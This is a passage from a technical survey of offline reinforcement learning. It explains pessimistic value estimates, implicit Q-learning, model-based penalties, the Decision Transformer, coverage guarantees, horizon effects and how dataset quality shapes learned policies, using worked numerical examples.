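Pessimistic value estimates can also help when a policy continues learning online after offline training. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, trained policies with CQL and then continued training them online, starting from either CQL's pessimistic Q-values or ordinary estimates for the same policy. On a simulated runner whose data mixed expert and mediocre behaviour, the ordinary estimates were too high for untried actions, and at one point the policy's return fell to zero. Starting from the pessimistic estimates prevented this collapse.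 When the data came from random actions, which cover far more of the possibilities, both kinds of estimate worked about equally well.

### Learning values from recorded actions only

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never computes the value of an unrecorded action while it learns its Q-values. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) uses a statistic called an expectile to estimate the value of the best recorded action in each state, without needing a list of the actions recorded there.

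An ordinary average is the number that minimises the squared errors on both sides of it. An expectile gives the two sides different weights. IQL trains a network V(s) to minimise the average of

w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

over recorded pairs, where w is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below. With τ = 0.5 this gives the average. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the highest Q-value among the recorded actions.

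In the start state of the two-step example, 90 records have a Q-value of 0.5 and ten have 0.54. With τ = 0.9, the upward pull on V is 0.9 × 10 × (0.54 − V) and the downward pull is 0.1 × 90 × (V − 0.5). These are equal when V = 0.52. V is 0.504 with τ = 0.5 and 0.537 with τ = 0.99. In the second state, every record has action L, so V is 0.6 for any τ and the false value of 1.5 for R is never used.

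IQL then trains Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error. It uses a separate V network to avoid mistaking a lucky outcome for a good action. In the variant where A sometimes brings a loss of 5, if nine of ten records reach the second state and one shows the loss, an expectile taken directly over these outcomes with τ = 0.99 would value A at 0.53, above B. A's true value is slightly below zero. IQL applies the expectile only to the choice of action and averages over what happens afterwards, so it values A at about −0.01.

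The policy comes last, from a weighted form of cloning. IQL trains π to maximise the average over the records of

exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a | s)

Records of better-than-expected actions count for more, and β sets how much more. At β = 0 this is plain cloning.

The weighting multiplies the recorded frequencies, so they still influence the policy. In the start state, A is better than B by only 0.04. With β = 10, the policy takes A 14% of the time, up from 10% in the data, so it mostly takes the worse action even though the Q-values rank the two correctly. A and B become equally likely only when β reaches about 55.

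V itself also gives little weight to rare good actions. In the maze where 99 people turned into the dead end and one towards the goal, the junction should be worth 1. With τ = 0.7, which *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives as the typical setting, IQL puts it at 0.02, and even τ = 0.99 gives only 0.5. IQL thus needs either good actions that are reasonably common in the data or settings of τ and β extreme enough to pick them out, but extreme settings make the result depend on very few records.

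Some later implementations replace the weighted cloning. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes training the policy as TD3+BC does, by raising Q(s, π(s)) with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. Because π(s) may be an action that is not in the dataset, errors in Q's estimates for such actions can affect the policy again. Even with weighted cloning, a network that outputs continuous actions can produce actions that are not in the dataset.

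### Penalising an uncertain model

Model-based methods first use supervised learning on the recorded transitions to train a network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy inside the learned model, as the ByteDance advertising system did for short stretches. The policy will learn to go to states where the model wrongly predicts high rewards, so the overestimation problem returns in another form.

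Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every simulated reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the weight on u. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likens this to VI-LCB, which subtracts an uncertainty penalty when it computes values. If u is never smaller than the true error, suitably measured, the policy's real return is at least as high as its return in the penalised model.

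No one can compute such a u without knowing the real system. MOPO instead trains several networks that each predict an average outcome and a spread around it, and uses the widest spread as u. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee. If the model in the two-step example predicts a reward of 1.5 for R and 0.6 for L, then with λ = 1 the penalty for R has to exceed the one for L by at least 0.9 to keep the policy from preferring R. But the networks learned to predict spreads from recorded actions, and the data contain no information about how wide the spread for R should be.

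Taking this risk lets the policy go beyond the recorded behaviour. Yu and colleagues took data from a simulated cheetah learning to run and rescored it with a reward for jumping. The best recorded episode scored about 1,800 under this reward. MOPO's policy scored about 4,000, while the best of the methods tested that keep the policy near the data scored about 1,070. MOPO did less well on data from a single half-trained policy, probably because the actions varied too little for the model to learn much.

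*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard cutoff instead. It labels a state-action pair "known" if the model's predicted probabilities are guaranteed to be within a set distance of the true ones. Every other pair leads to an extra state called HALT, where the policy loses κ at every step forever. With κ = 1 and a discount of 0.9, HALT lowers the value of R by 9, so L has a much higher value. If ten records are too few for A to count as known, the policy takes B.

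In practice, the guarantee again cannot be achieved. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the practical version of MOReL trains several models and labels a state-action pair unknown when any two models' predictions of the next state differ by more than a threshold. The method fails if all the models make the same mistake. MOPO's graded penalty allows a policy to take a few risky steps on the way back to states the data covers, while MOReL's HALT state prevents this.

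These penalties track the model's error well but distance from the data less accurately, because a model can be right about situations far from any record. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found this by comparing several penalties with the model's actual error and with the distance to the nearest recorded pair. A policy trained with these penalties stays where the model seems reliable, and an auditor cannot find the limits of that region from the dataset alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty to policies for real robots.

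### Asking for a high return

The Decision Transformer of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, has no Q-values at all. It treats each trajectory as a sequence of return-to-go, state, action, return-to-go, state, action, and so on. The return-to-go at step t is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end:

R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

The model, a transformer like those behind chatbots, predicts each action from what comes before it in the sequence. The first return-to-go is the return the user requests, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. The method uses neither a maximum nor bootstrapping, so a bad guess about R cannot spread to earlier states.

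This works in the two-step example. The undiscounted return is 0.6 for A followed by L and 0.5 for B. If the user asks for 0.6, the model takes A and then L, because every record with that return contains those actions. Ten records are enough, and no penalty prevents the model from choosing this sequence.

In the earlier variant where A sometimes brings a loss of 5, nine episodes of A end with 0.6 and one ends with −5. If the user asks for a return of 0.6, the model still chooses A every time, because the episode with the loss has a different return and so doesn't affect that choice. The policy's true average return is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.04, compared with 0.5 for B.

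Bayes' rule gives the general form. A model that fits the data perfectly chooses actions with probability

P(a | s, R̂) ∝ π_β(a | s) · P(R̂ | s, a)

where π_β is the behaviour policy. The last factor is the chance that the action leads to exactly the requested return. It contains no information about what happens the rest of the time. More data would not help, since in a million episodes every return of 0.6 would still follow A. A Q-value method with the same ten records averages over good and bad outcomes and picks B.

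Conditioning on a high return is therefore safe only if the return depends mainly on the actions. One remedy is to label each record with the average return expected from that point, but this requires a value estimate, which the Decision Transformer was designed to avoid. Standard benchmarks barely test this weakness because their simulated robots behave almost deterministically. In *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Caunhye and Jeewa (2025) tested one of these robots, a four-legged walker, and found the Decision Transformer less sensitive than CQL and IQL to how often rewards arrive. *Decision Titan* (2026) addresses long-term memory for such models. Longer memory would help in tasks where early events matter later, but it would not let the model reliably reproduce a return that depended on luck.

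### Generative policies and action chunks

Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 uses richer policy networks. A policy that outputs a single best guess cannot represent a mix of drivers who swerve left and drivers who swerve right, but a flow policy can. To train one, the algorithm takes an action a recorded in state s, random noise z and a time t between 0 and 1, and forms the mixture x = (1 − t)z + ta. A network v(x, t, s) learns to predict the direction a − z. When the policy runs, it starts from fresh noise and follows v in small steps to reach an action. Some noise samples lead to "left" and others to "right", with few ending in between.

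Each action now takes several passes through the network, which is slow for a robot and makes it harder to train the policy towards higher Q-values. One-step versions learn to turn noise into an action in a single pass. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* builds such a policy using IQL's value estimates.

A better generator makes fewer stray proposals like R, so an algorithm can draw many candidates at less risk. But the generator reproduces the dataset's bad actions as accurately as its good ones, and the algorithm still uses the Q-values to choose between them.

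Action chunking also changes the value estimates. With chunks of h actions, the Q-function estimates the value of a whole chunk. Its target is the discounted sum of the h recorded rewards plus γʰ times the value of the next chunk. Bootstrapping happens every h steps instead of every step, so an error passes through fewer updates before it reaches the start of the trajectory.

With h = 2, "A then L" becomes a single action in the two-step example. Its target of 0.54 uses only recorded rewards. If the count penalty of 0.5/√n applies once per chunk, "A then L" overtakes B at 30 records instead of 106.

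The drawback is that the policy can't react within a chunk. If A leads somewhere unexpected, the policy still takes L. There are also far more possible chunks than single actions. With ten actions and h = 5 there are 100,000, and a dataset will contain few of them. The dataset still has no records of "A then R", and the network's estimate for it can still be too high, so a chunked policy needs a generative model or a penalty, as any other policy does.

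## What can a given dataset teach, however good the algorithm?

Penalties and generative models keep a policy away from actions missing from the dataset, but they add no information about those actions. The best policy an algorithm can learn therefore depends on which states and actions the dataset contains, and how often each appears.

### Measuring coverage

Suppose a policy π takes action a in state s with frequency d^π(s, a), and the dataset contains that pair with frequency μ(s, a). The policy's coverage ratio is the largest value of the first divided by the second, over all states and actions:

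C^π = max d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measures both frequencies as shares of all steps, discounting the policy's later steps. For the two-step example, shares of episodes are simpler. The best policy always takes A in the start state, while the data contain A in 10% of episodes, so the ratio for A is 1/0.1 = 10. The ratio for L in the second state is also 10.

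| Policy | Coverage ratio | True return |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour policy | 1 | 0.504 |
| Always B | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| A, then L | 10 | 0.54 |
| A, then R | Infinite | −0.9 |

With a ratio of 10, an algorithm can learn about as much about "A, then L" from the 100 recorded episodes as it would from ten episodes of that policy.

Many older guarantees for offline learning required a limit on the ratio of every possible policy. The two-step dataset does not meet this requirement because it has no record of R. It would do so only if the behaviour policy sometimes took R, losing 1 each time. If the policy took R in one of the ten episodes with A, the largest ratio would be 100, and the best policy's ratio would rise slightly, to 11. To meet the same requirement, a hospital would have to give some patients treatments that its doctors believe are harmful. Rashidinejad and colleagues require only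 a finite ratio for one good policy, usually the best one, and write this ratio as C*. If the data came from an expert who always acts optimally, C* is 1.

### What pessimism guarantees

Even when the data cover the best policy well, poorly covered actions can mislead an algorithm. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a problem with a single state, where the best action always gives a reward of 0.5 and each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If 20 of the other actions have one record each, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one of those records shows a 1. An algorithm that picks the highest average reward would then choose an action with an expected reward of only 0.25. A larger dataset does not always fix this. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset size from 500 records up, there is a problem where the best action makes up over 90% of the records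 and this algorithm still gets almost 0.3 less reward per decision, on average, than the best action would give.

Pessimism removes this kind of error. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse an algorithm that works backwards from the last step of an episode. At each step h it estimates the value of every action, subtracts a penalty Γₕ(s, a), and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty must be at least as large as the error of the one-step estimate, for all states and actions at once, with high probability. If it is, the learned policy π̂ falls short of the optimal policy π* by at most

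J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 · Σₕ E_π*[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)]

where J is the expected return and the average runs over the states and actions that the optimal policy visits. The proof has three steps:

1. Each penalty is at least as large as the error, so the learned policy's estimated return is no higher than its true return.
2. The algorithm chose the policy with the highest estimated return, so the optimal policy's estimate is no higher than that.
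3. The optimal policy's estimate is at most 2Γ too low at each step, because the algorithm subtracts Γ and the error can lower the estimate by up to Γ more.

The uncertainty about R does not appear in the bound, because the optimal policy never takes R. The shortfall depends only on how well the data cover the optimal policy's path.

The same argument works with any other policy in place of π*. In the two-step example with the earlier penalty of 0.5/√n, the bound for "A, then L" guarantees a return of at least 0.54 − 0.60 = −0.06, which is useless. The bound for B guarantees at least 0.5 − 0.11 = 0.39. Both bounds hold, so the learner is guaranteed at least 0.39, and it actually takes B and earns 0.5. With 100,000 episodes in the same proportions, the bound for "A, then L" rises to 0.52. No policy that always takes B can earn that much, so the learner must take A at least some of the time.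 In general, the learner does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well.

For a single decision, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the shortfall is at most about √(C*/N), apart from a logarithmic factor, where C* is the coverage ratio and N is the number of records. Halving the shortfall takes four times as much data, and keeping it the same when C* is ten times as large takes ten times as much. When C* is 2 or more, no algorithm can do better in the worst case. For longer tasks, their bound also depends on the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Doubling the horizon, for example by raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95, multiplies the data needed for the same shortfall by up to 32. Their lower bound shows that a factor of 8 is unavoidable in the worst case.

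When C* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the records, and ignoring rewards and picking the most common action can work better. The expected loss of this rule then shrinks exponentially with N. But in the start state of the two-step example, the rule would choose B no matter how large the dataset grew. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of their penalty is best both when C* is below 2 and when it is higher, and C* is usually unknown. This conflict is specific to problems with one state. They show that with two or more states and one decision per episode, the pessimistic rule is close to optimal for every C*.

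These guarantees need a penalty that is provably large enough. Jin and colleagues construct one for problems where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features:

Γ(s, a) = β · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

Here φ is the feature vector of the state-action pair, Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the records, and β is a constant. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the penalty becomes β/√(n + 1), almost the same as the count penalty. Neural networks have no comparable formula, so the theorem does not strictly apply to practical algorithms such as MOPO.

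Jin and colleagues assume nothing about coverage, and they allow the behaviour policy to change while it collects data. They do assume that each reward and next state depend only on the recorded state and action. The airline records that omit the season violate this assumption, so pessimism would not correct the mistaken link between prices and sales.

### When good coverage is not enough

A neural network or a linear model can estimate values for states that are not in the dataset. In supervised learning, a linear model predicts well on new inputs if the true answer is linear in the features and the training examples vary enough in every feature. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) show in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that the same conditions are not enough for offline reinforcement learning. They assume that the Q-values of every policy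 are exactly linear in d known features and that the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible. Even then, any algorithm may need on the order of (d/2)^H records to estimate a policy's value in a task of H steps.

Their proof uses a task built to amplify small errors. Let m be d/2.

- Each step has m ordinary states and one special state. The data contain every ordinary state with both actions, but never a special state.
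- The special state's feature vector is the sum of m ordinary feature vectors, divided by √m. Because values are linear in the features, the special state is worth √m times as much as taking the first action in an ordinary state.
- The first action in an ordinary state leads to the special state of the next step, so the value grows by another factor of √m with each step back from the end.
- In the last step, the ordinary states pay 1 or −1 at random. The average is either exactly 0 or m^(−H/2).

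A policy that begins in the first special state is worth 0 if the average reward is 0, and 1 if the average reward is m^(−H/2). To find out which, an algorithm must tell a fair coin from a very slightly biased one. With eight features and 10 steps, the average reward is either 0 or about 0.001, and distinguishing the two takes on the order of a million records. With 20 steps, it takes about a trillion.

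The same difficulty applies to choosing a policy. Wang and colleagues add a first decision much like the one in the two-step example. One action gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode, and the other leads into the hard task. The right choice depends on whether the hard task is worth 0 or 1.

This does not contradict the guarantees for pessimism. The data cover every feature but not the special states, so the policy's coverage ratio is infinite. Jin and colleagues also make a stronger assumption about the features, namely that a Bellman update of any linear function gives another linear function. Wang and colleagues confirm that this property, called completeness, is enough when combined with good feature coverage.

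The other way to avoid this problem is to have data that resemble what the policy will encounter. For this case, Wang and colleagues give a bound on the squared error that contains a product with one factor per step, each measuring the mismatch at that step. If every factor is 1.1, the product is 117 after 50 steps and almost 14,000 after 100. A small mismatch at each step can therefore ruin the estimate for a long task.

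Data that cover the states and actions themselves, and not just the features, can still be insufficient, even if the model can represent the true values. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proves this and attributes the difficulty to "over-coverage", where the data include states that policies rarely or never reach. It also shows that the gap between the amounts of data needed offline and online can be arbitrarily large, even with a small, fixed number of features.

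These are worst cases, and real features are seldom this unfavorable. But an auditor can't conclude that a dataset supports accurate value estimates just because it varies in every feature.

### How small errors add up

Long tasks cause trouble even when the data cover everything. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, give a short derivation for a chain of steps with no randomness and no discount. Let eₜ be the mismatch between the estimate at step t and its one-step target:

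eₜ = Qₜ − rₜ − Qₜ₊₁

The true values satisfy the same equation with a mismatch of zero. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that eₜ is the error in Qₜ minus the error in Qₜ₊₁. So if the final value is known exactly, the error in Qₜ is the sum of the mismatches from step t onwards.

Suppose every mismatch has size 0.01. In a 1,000-step task, the first estimate is off by 10 if the mismatches all have the same sign, and typically by about 0.3 if their signs are random and independent. The average squared training loss is 0.0001 in both cases. Here many small errors can add up while the loss stays tiny, whereas in the two-step example the loss was zero despite one large error about R. A discount factor below 1 limits the build-up, but it also reduces the weight of rewards that come late in the task.

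Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data would solve the problem. They generated up to a billion transitions per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount, for four of the hardest tasks in OGBench, a benchmark of simulated robots. The tasks were rearranging eight cubes with a robot arm, solving two button puzzles, and walking a humanoid robot through a giant maze. To remove other difficulties, the team gave the algorithms exact positions instead of camera images and left out goals that were unlike the data.

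None of the four standard methods they tested, which included IQL and a form of behaviour cloning, solved all the tasks. All four failed completely with the eight cubes, and success rates often levelled off far below 100%. They also tried networks up to 35 times larger, with as many as 591 million parameters. The larger networks improved performance on some tasks without solving them, and sometimes made it worse.

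Park and colleagues argue against poor coverage as an explanation because the same algorithms solved versions of the tasks with fewer objects, using data from the same collection program. This evidence is indirect, since eight cubes have far more possible arrangements than two. Stronger evidence comes from other methods that made progress on the hard tasks with the same data.

Park and colleagues isolated the effect of task length in a simpler experiment. They built a "combination lock", a row of up to 4,096 states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The data covered every state and action evenly, so the algorithm needed no pessimism. The researchers compared ordinary Q-learning with a version whose targets, like those for action chunks, added up 64 recorded rewards before bootstrapping.

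The two versions had similar training losses, but the one-step version had much larger errors in its Q-values, and these errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little. Multi-step targets often improved results substantially on the robot tasks too.

Long tasks also make the policy itself harder to learn, because the right action now may depend on a goal hundreds of steps away. Park and colleagues therefore split the policy into one part that proposes a nearby subgoal and another that picks actions to reach it. Their method, SHARSA, samples several subgoals from a cloned model, chooses the one with the highest estimated value, and uses a second cloned policy to reach it. Only SHARSA and a variant of it made real progress on all four tasks, and no method mastered them all.

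### Shortening the chain

Multi-step targets have a cost, because they include the results of whatever the behaviour policy did next. Suppose that in the two-step example, three of the ten episodes with A had continued with R instead of L. A one-step target would still value A at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, since L is the best recorded action in the second state. A two-step target would average over what actually followed:

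0.9 × (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × (−1)) = 0.108

The policy would then choose B. Longer targets thus reduce the build-up of errors, but they penalise a good action if the person or program that took it went on to take bad ones. Several methods from 2026 try to avoid this by choosing how far each target extends.

Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning, the method of Xu and colleagues, compares each recorded action with several alternatives drawn from a model of the behaviour policy. If the recorded action's Q-value is at least as high as the best alternative's, the target continues along the recorded trajectory. Otherwise it stops and bootstraps from the best alternative. In the example, with correct Q-values in the second state, the target would continue through L and stop before R. Its value would be 0.54 in both cases.

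On combination-lock tasks with some wrong actions in the data, this method had lower value errors than both one-step and 64-step targets. In a set of OGBench tasks, 77% of its targets covered only one step and none covered more than six, so the improvement came from choosing which targets to extend. However, the method depends on the Q-values it is trying to improve. If they rank actions wrongly, it can follow a bad action or reject a good one.

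The main results of Xu and colleagues are limited evidence about what a fixed dataset can teach, because they came after a million further training steps with online interaction. The method then reached an average success rate of 74% on six groups of tasks, against 49% for the best fixed-length method. After offline training alone, it averaged 40%, while two competing methods for long tasks averaged 34% and 21%. In a giant maze for a four-legged robot, it succeeded 1% of the time after offline training and 87% after online training.

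*Value stitching* takes a more flexible approach. Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, train a function G(s, s⁺, k) to estimate the reward collected on the way from state s to state s⁺ in exactly k steps. The value of s is then the best combination of a segment and what follows it:

V(s) = max [G(s, sₖ, k) + γᵏ · V(sₖ)]

The maximum runs over both the length k and the state sₖ where the segment ends. A generative model trained on the data proposes the candidates. This extends the stitching in the first section's maze by letting the algorithm join segments of different lengths instead of single steps.

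Zheng and colleagues trained only on fixed data. Their method averaged a 64% success rate on 30 standard OGBench tasks, compared with 59% for the best alternative, and 12% on 20 harder tasks, compared with 7%. With four cubes, it succeeded only 1% of the time. The formula can also fail when outcomes are random. In the variant of the two-step example where A sometimes brings a loss of 5, the maximum would select A's lucky outcome and leave out the loss, much as the Decision Transformer does.

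With a learned model, an algorithm can avoid following the recorded actions at all. An ordinary model predicts one step at a time and feeds each prediction back in, so its errors compound. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, Chung, Lee and Oh (2026) train a model to predict directly the state the current policy will reach after n steps, for any n. Their algorithm uses these predictions in its value targets and caps n because distant predictions are hard to learn. They report a 14% higher average success rate than the strongest competing method across 100 OGBench tasks.

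This still involves some bootstrapping, because the model learns its prediction for n + 1 steps from its own prediction for n steps, starting one step later. It can also be wrong about unfamiliar actions, so Chung and colleagues sometimes substitute the recorded action during training. The model's longer predictions still depend on what the dataset covers.

### What short segments can hide

Shortening the horizon can also remove information needed to learn a good policy. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) proves this for algorithms that train only on segments of a fixed length H. In its simplest example, an agent makes a single choice at the start and then walks down a corridor. At the end it receives a reward of 1 if the choice was good and 0 if it was bad. The algorithm trains only on H-step segments that begin after the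 choice and end before the reward. These segments look the same whichever choice the agent made, so the algorithm cannot learn which choice was better, even from unlimited data.

In a second example, an algorithm adds up rewards over a short period and ignores the rest. A greedy action earns a reward of 1 at each of the period's H + 1 steps, but taking it even once leads to a large penalty after the period. With H = 10 and a penalty of 100, the greedy policy collects 11 within the period and finishes with −89. A patient policy finishes with 0, but the algorithm ranks the greedy one higher.

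The proofs are sound, but they cover fewer methods than the paper's title suggests. Multi-step Q-learning adds the estimated value of the state at the end of each segment, so later rewards can still affect earlier estimates. It can also use segments that include the first choice. If the state records that choice, or anything else that determines the final reward, the algorithm can pass the reward back from segment to segment. Nidadala and Guthi argue that gains like those Park and colleagues found, which they do not dispute, depend on the task and on how the data represent it.

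The failure can therefore begin when someone prepares the dataset. Suppose a hospital cuts its records into ten-day windows, and a drug given on the first day causes harm on the thirtieth. If every window lists the drugs a patient has already received, a method that bootstraps can connect the harm to the drug. If the windows leave out earlier treatment, patients who received the drug may look the same as those who did not, in which case no algorithm trained only on the windows can tell them apart.

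## How do the contents of the dataset shape the policy?

The same algorithm can learn very different policies from two datasets for the same task. One dataset may record skilled behaviour and the other clumsy behaviour, or one may contain a much wider range of actions. In some experiments, the dataset affected the policy more than the reward did, although in principle the reward makes up for such differences by indicating which recorded actions turned out well.

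### Quality and coverage

*Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) describes a trade-off between good behaviour and varied behaviour. Data from a fixed rule of thumb are hard to improve on, because each state appears with only one action. Random behaviour produces many actions, but only in the states it can reach.

Schweighofer and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two properties separately:

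- Trajectory quality is the average return of the recorded trajectories, rescaled to allow comparisons between tasks.
- State-action coverage is the number of different state-action pairs in the dataset, divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size. The reference is the training history of an online agent.

In the two-step example, a quality of 0 represents random choices and 1 represents the best policy. We assume the reference dataset contains all four state-action pairs.

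| Episodes in the dataset | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 90 with B, 10 with A then L (the original data) | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 90 with B, 10 with A then R | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 100 with B | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| 100 with A then L | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 with random choices | About 0 | 1 |

The dataset with only B has almost the same quality as the original data, but no algorithm could learn from it that A followed by L is better. The dataset with R in place of L has the same coverage as the original, but no algorithm could learn the best policy from it either. The coverage ratio from the previous section would distinguish these datasets because it depends on the policy one wants to learn, whereas Schweighofer and colleagues' measure counts every pair equally.

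The count also ignores how often each pair appears. It is a simpler substitute for the entropy used in their theory, which does take frequency into account. The original two-step dataset has three different pairs, but most of its records are of B, so by entropy it is only as varied as a dataset with 1.8 equally common pairs.

The researchers built 150 datasets from six small environments and trained nine algorithms on them, in 6,750 runs. Ordinary Q-learning methods needed high coverage to find a good policy, which fits the account of overestimation in the second section. Algorithms that keep the policy near the data did well when either quality or coverage was high. Cloning matched the best offline algorithms when quality was high.

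Later results do not show that one property matters more in general. In *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), which trains policies for large populations of interacting agents, coverage predicted performance well, and quality mattered less except when the data were purely expert or purely random. But coverage can be hard to measure usefully, and *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports unsatisfying results from its own measure of state coverage.

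Which dataset produces the better policy can also depend on how closely the policy fits the data. *State Diversity Matters in Offline Behavior Distillation* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2025) used simulated robots to compare data from medium and expert policies with more varied data from policies ranging from random to medium. For a two-legged walker, the policy trained on the medium-expert data scored 107 and the one trained on the varied data scored 85, where 100 is expert level. The study then compressed each dataset into a tiny synthetic one. A policy trained on the synthetic data reproduces the original actions less accurately, and in this case the varied data gave the better result, 55 against 42. The ranking also reversed for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, while the two kinds of data were nearly equal for the one-legged Hopper.

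Lei and colleagues attribute this to a less accurate policy more often reaching states around the expert's path, which the varied data include more of. An overseer who expects a policy to make mistakes therefore has a reason to prefer varied data, even if a perfect copy of the expert would score higher.

### Where the data came from

The origin of the data may matter too. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, tuning each algorithm's settings for each dataset.

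The researchers sorted the 57 datasets with continuous actions by origin. Agents trained with reinforcement learning produced 32 of them, scripts produced eight, and humans produced seven. Six combined a planner with a trained agent, and four came at least partly from cloned policies. They ranked the algorithms within each group and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. τ is the share of algorithm pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

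The average τ between groups was about 0.17, compared with about 0.26 for randomly chosen groups of the same sizes. Ten algorithms form 45 pairs, so, ignoring ties, two rankings agree on about 26 pairs when τ is 0.17 and about 28 when it is 0.26. Rankings based on small groups of datasets therefore disagree a lot even when the groups are random, and differences in origin make them disagree slightly more. The study can't fully separate the effect of origin from that of task, since all the datasets on walking and running came from trained agents.

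The best algorithm varied with the source of the data. An imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions did best on human data, the Decision Transformer on data from cloned policies, implicit Q-learning on data from trained agents, and batch-constrained Q-learning on data from scripts. A hospital choosing an algorithm for its doctors' records should therefore not rely on a ranking based on tests with simulated robots.

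Five of the algorithms also ran on Atari games. Filtered cloning, which imitates only the trajectories with the highest returns, did best, followed by ordinary cloning and then CQL. Filtered cloning can't join two poor trajectories, as the maze in the first section showed, so its success suggests that these datasets rarely required stitching. The datasets were also small, and values may have been too hard to estimate from only 100,000 states per game. Earlier Atari tests by Fujimoto, Conti and co-workers used 10 million transitions per game.

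Omi and colleagues also show that comparisons between algorithms can easily mislead. In 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset, results varied more with the algorithm's settings than with the random seed. When they picked 10 to 15 of the continuous-action datasets at random, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first in 21 to 25% of the samples.

They then trained a model to recommend three algorithms for a new dataset, based on a description of the data and the task. The three included the best algorithm for 63% of the datasets, compared with 47% for always recommending the three best algorithms overall. The data's origin and the average episode length were the most useful features, and dataset size added little.

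### Scoring a dataset before training

Knowing a dataset's quality would help in choosing settings as well as algorithms. *Expert or Not?* (Asadulaev, Karray and Takac, 2025) tested 12 values of α in TD3+BC, where a higher α makes the policy copy the data less. Raising α improved results on poor data, but on good data it either had no effect or worsened results.

They propose a score, the Bellman-Wasserstein distance, that requires no trained policy. Computing it takes three steps:

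1. Train a Q-network on the recorded behaviour. The targets use the next recorded action, so there is no maximum to select an overestimated one.
2. In each sampled state s, draw random actions a′ and compare them with the recorded action a. The cost of matching a with a′ is Q(s, a′) − ‖a′ − a‖², where the subtracted term is the squared distance between the actions.
3. Find the cheapest way to match all the recorded actions with random ones. The score is the total cost, which two small networks estimate.

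The researchers tested the score on datasets for three simulated robots and compared it with the average result of seven offline algorithms on each dataset. The score followed this average more closely than the other measures they tried. For the walker, the score rose from 0.25 for random data to 543 for expert data. Computing it took about ten minutes on an old graphics card, roughly a tenth of the time needed to train a policy.

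The score is less informative than its name suggests. Better datasets get higher scores even though a greater distance from random actions lowers the score, so the increase must come mainly from the Q-values. In the published results for the five standard datasets per robot, ranking the datasets by average recorded reward gives the same order as ranking them by the score for every robot.

For Hopper, both measures rank some datasets in the wrong order. Data from a half-trained agent scored 306 and data from an agent's training history scored 238, but the seven algorithms did better on the training history, averaging 76 compared with 62. This is probably because the training history is more varied, and neither measure captures variety. The score also can't be used to compare datasets for different tasks, since mediocre data for HalfCheetah scored higher than expert data for Hopper.

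### Good policies from wrong rewards

Average returns and Q-values are only as reliable as the recorded rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random values between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents in all, and many of those trained on wrong rewards still learned good policies.

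This can happen, for example, in a small grid containing a key and some lava. The true reward is 1 for reaching the key and −1 for touching the lava. The recorded behaviour is poor. A run ends at once if it touches the lava, and at a time limit if it wanders about. A run that reaches the key counts as staying there forever.

Li and colleagues trained the pessimistic algorithm of Jin and co-workers on these data, with low starting values. It learned the same policy, which goes to the key, with each of the three wrong rewards. A policy trained by behavior cloning failed.

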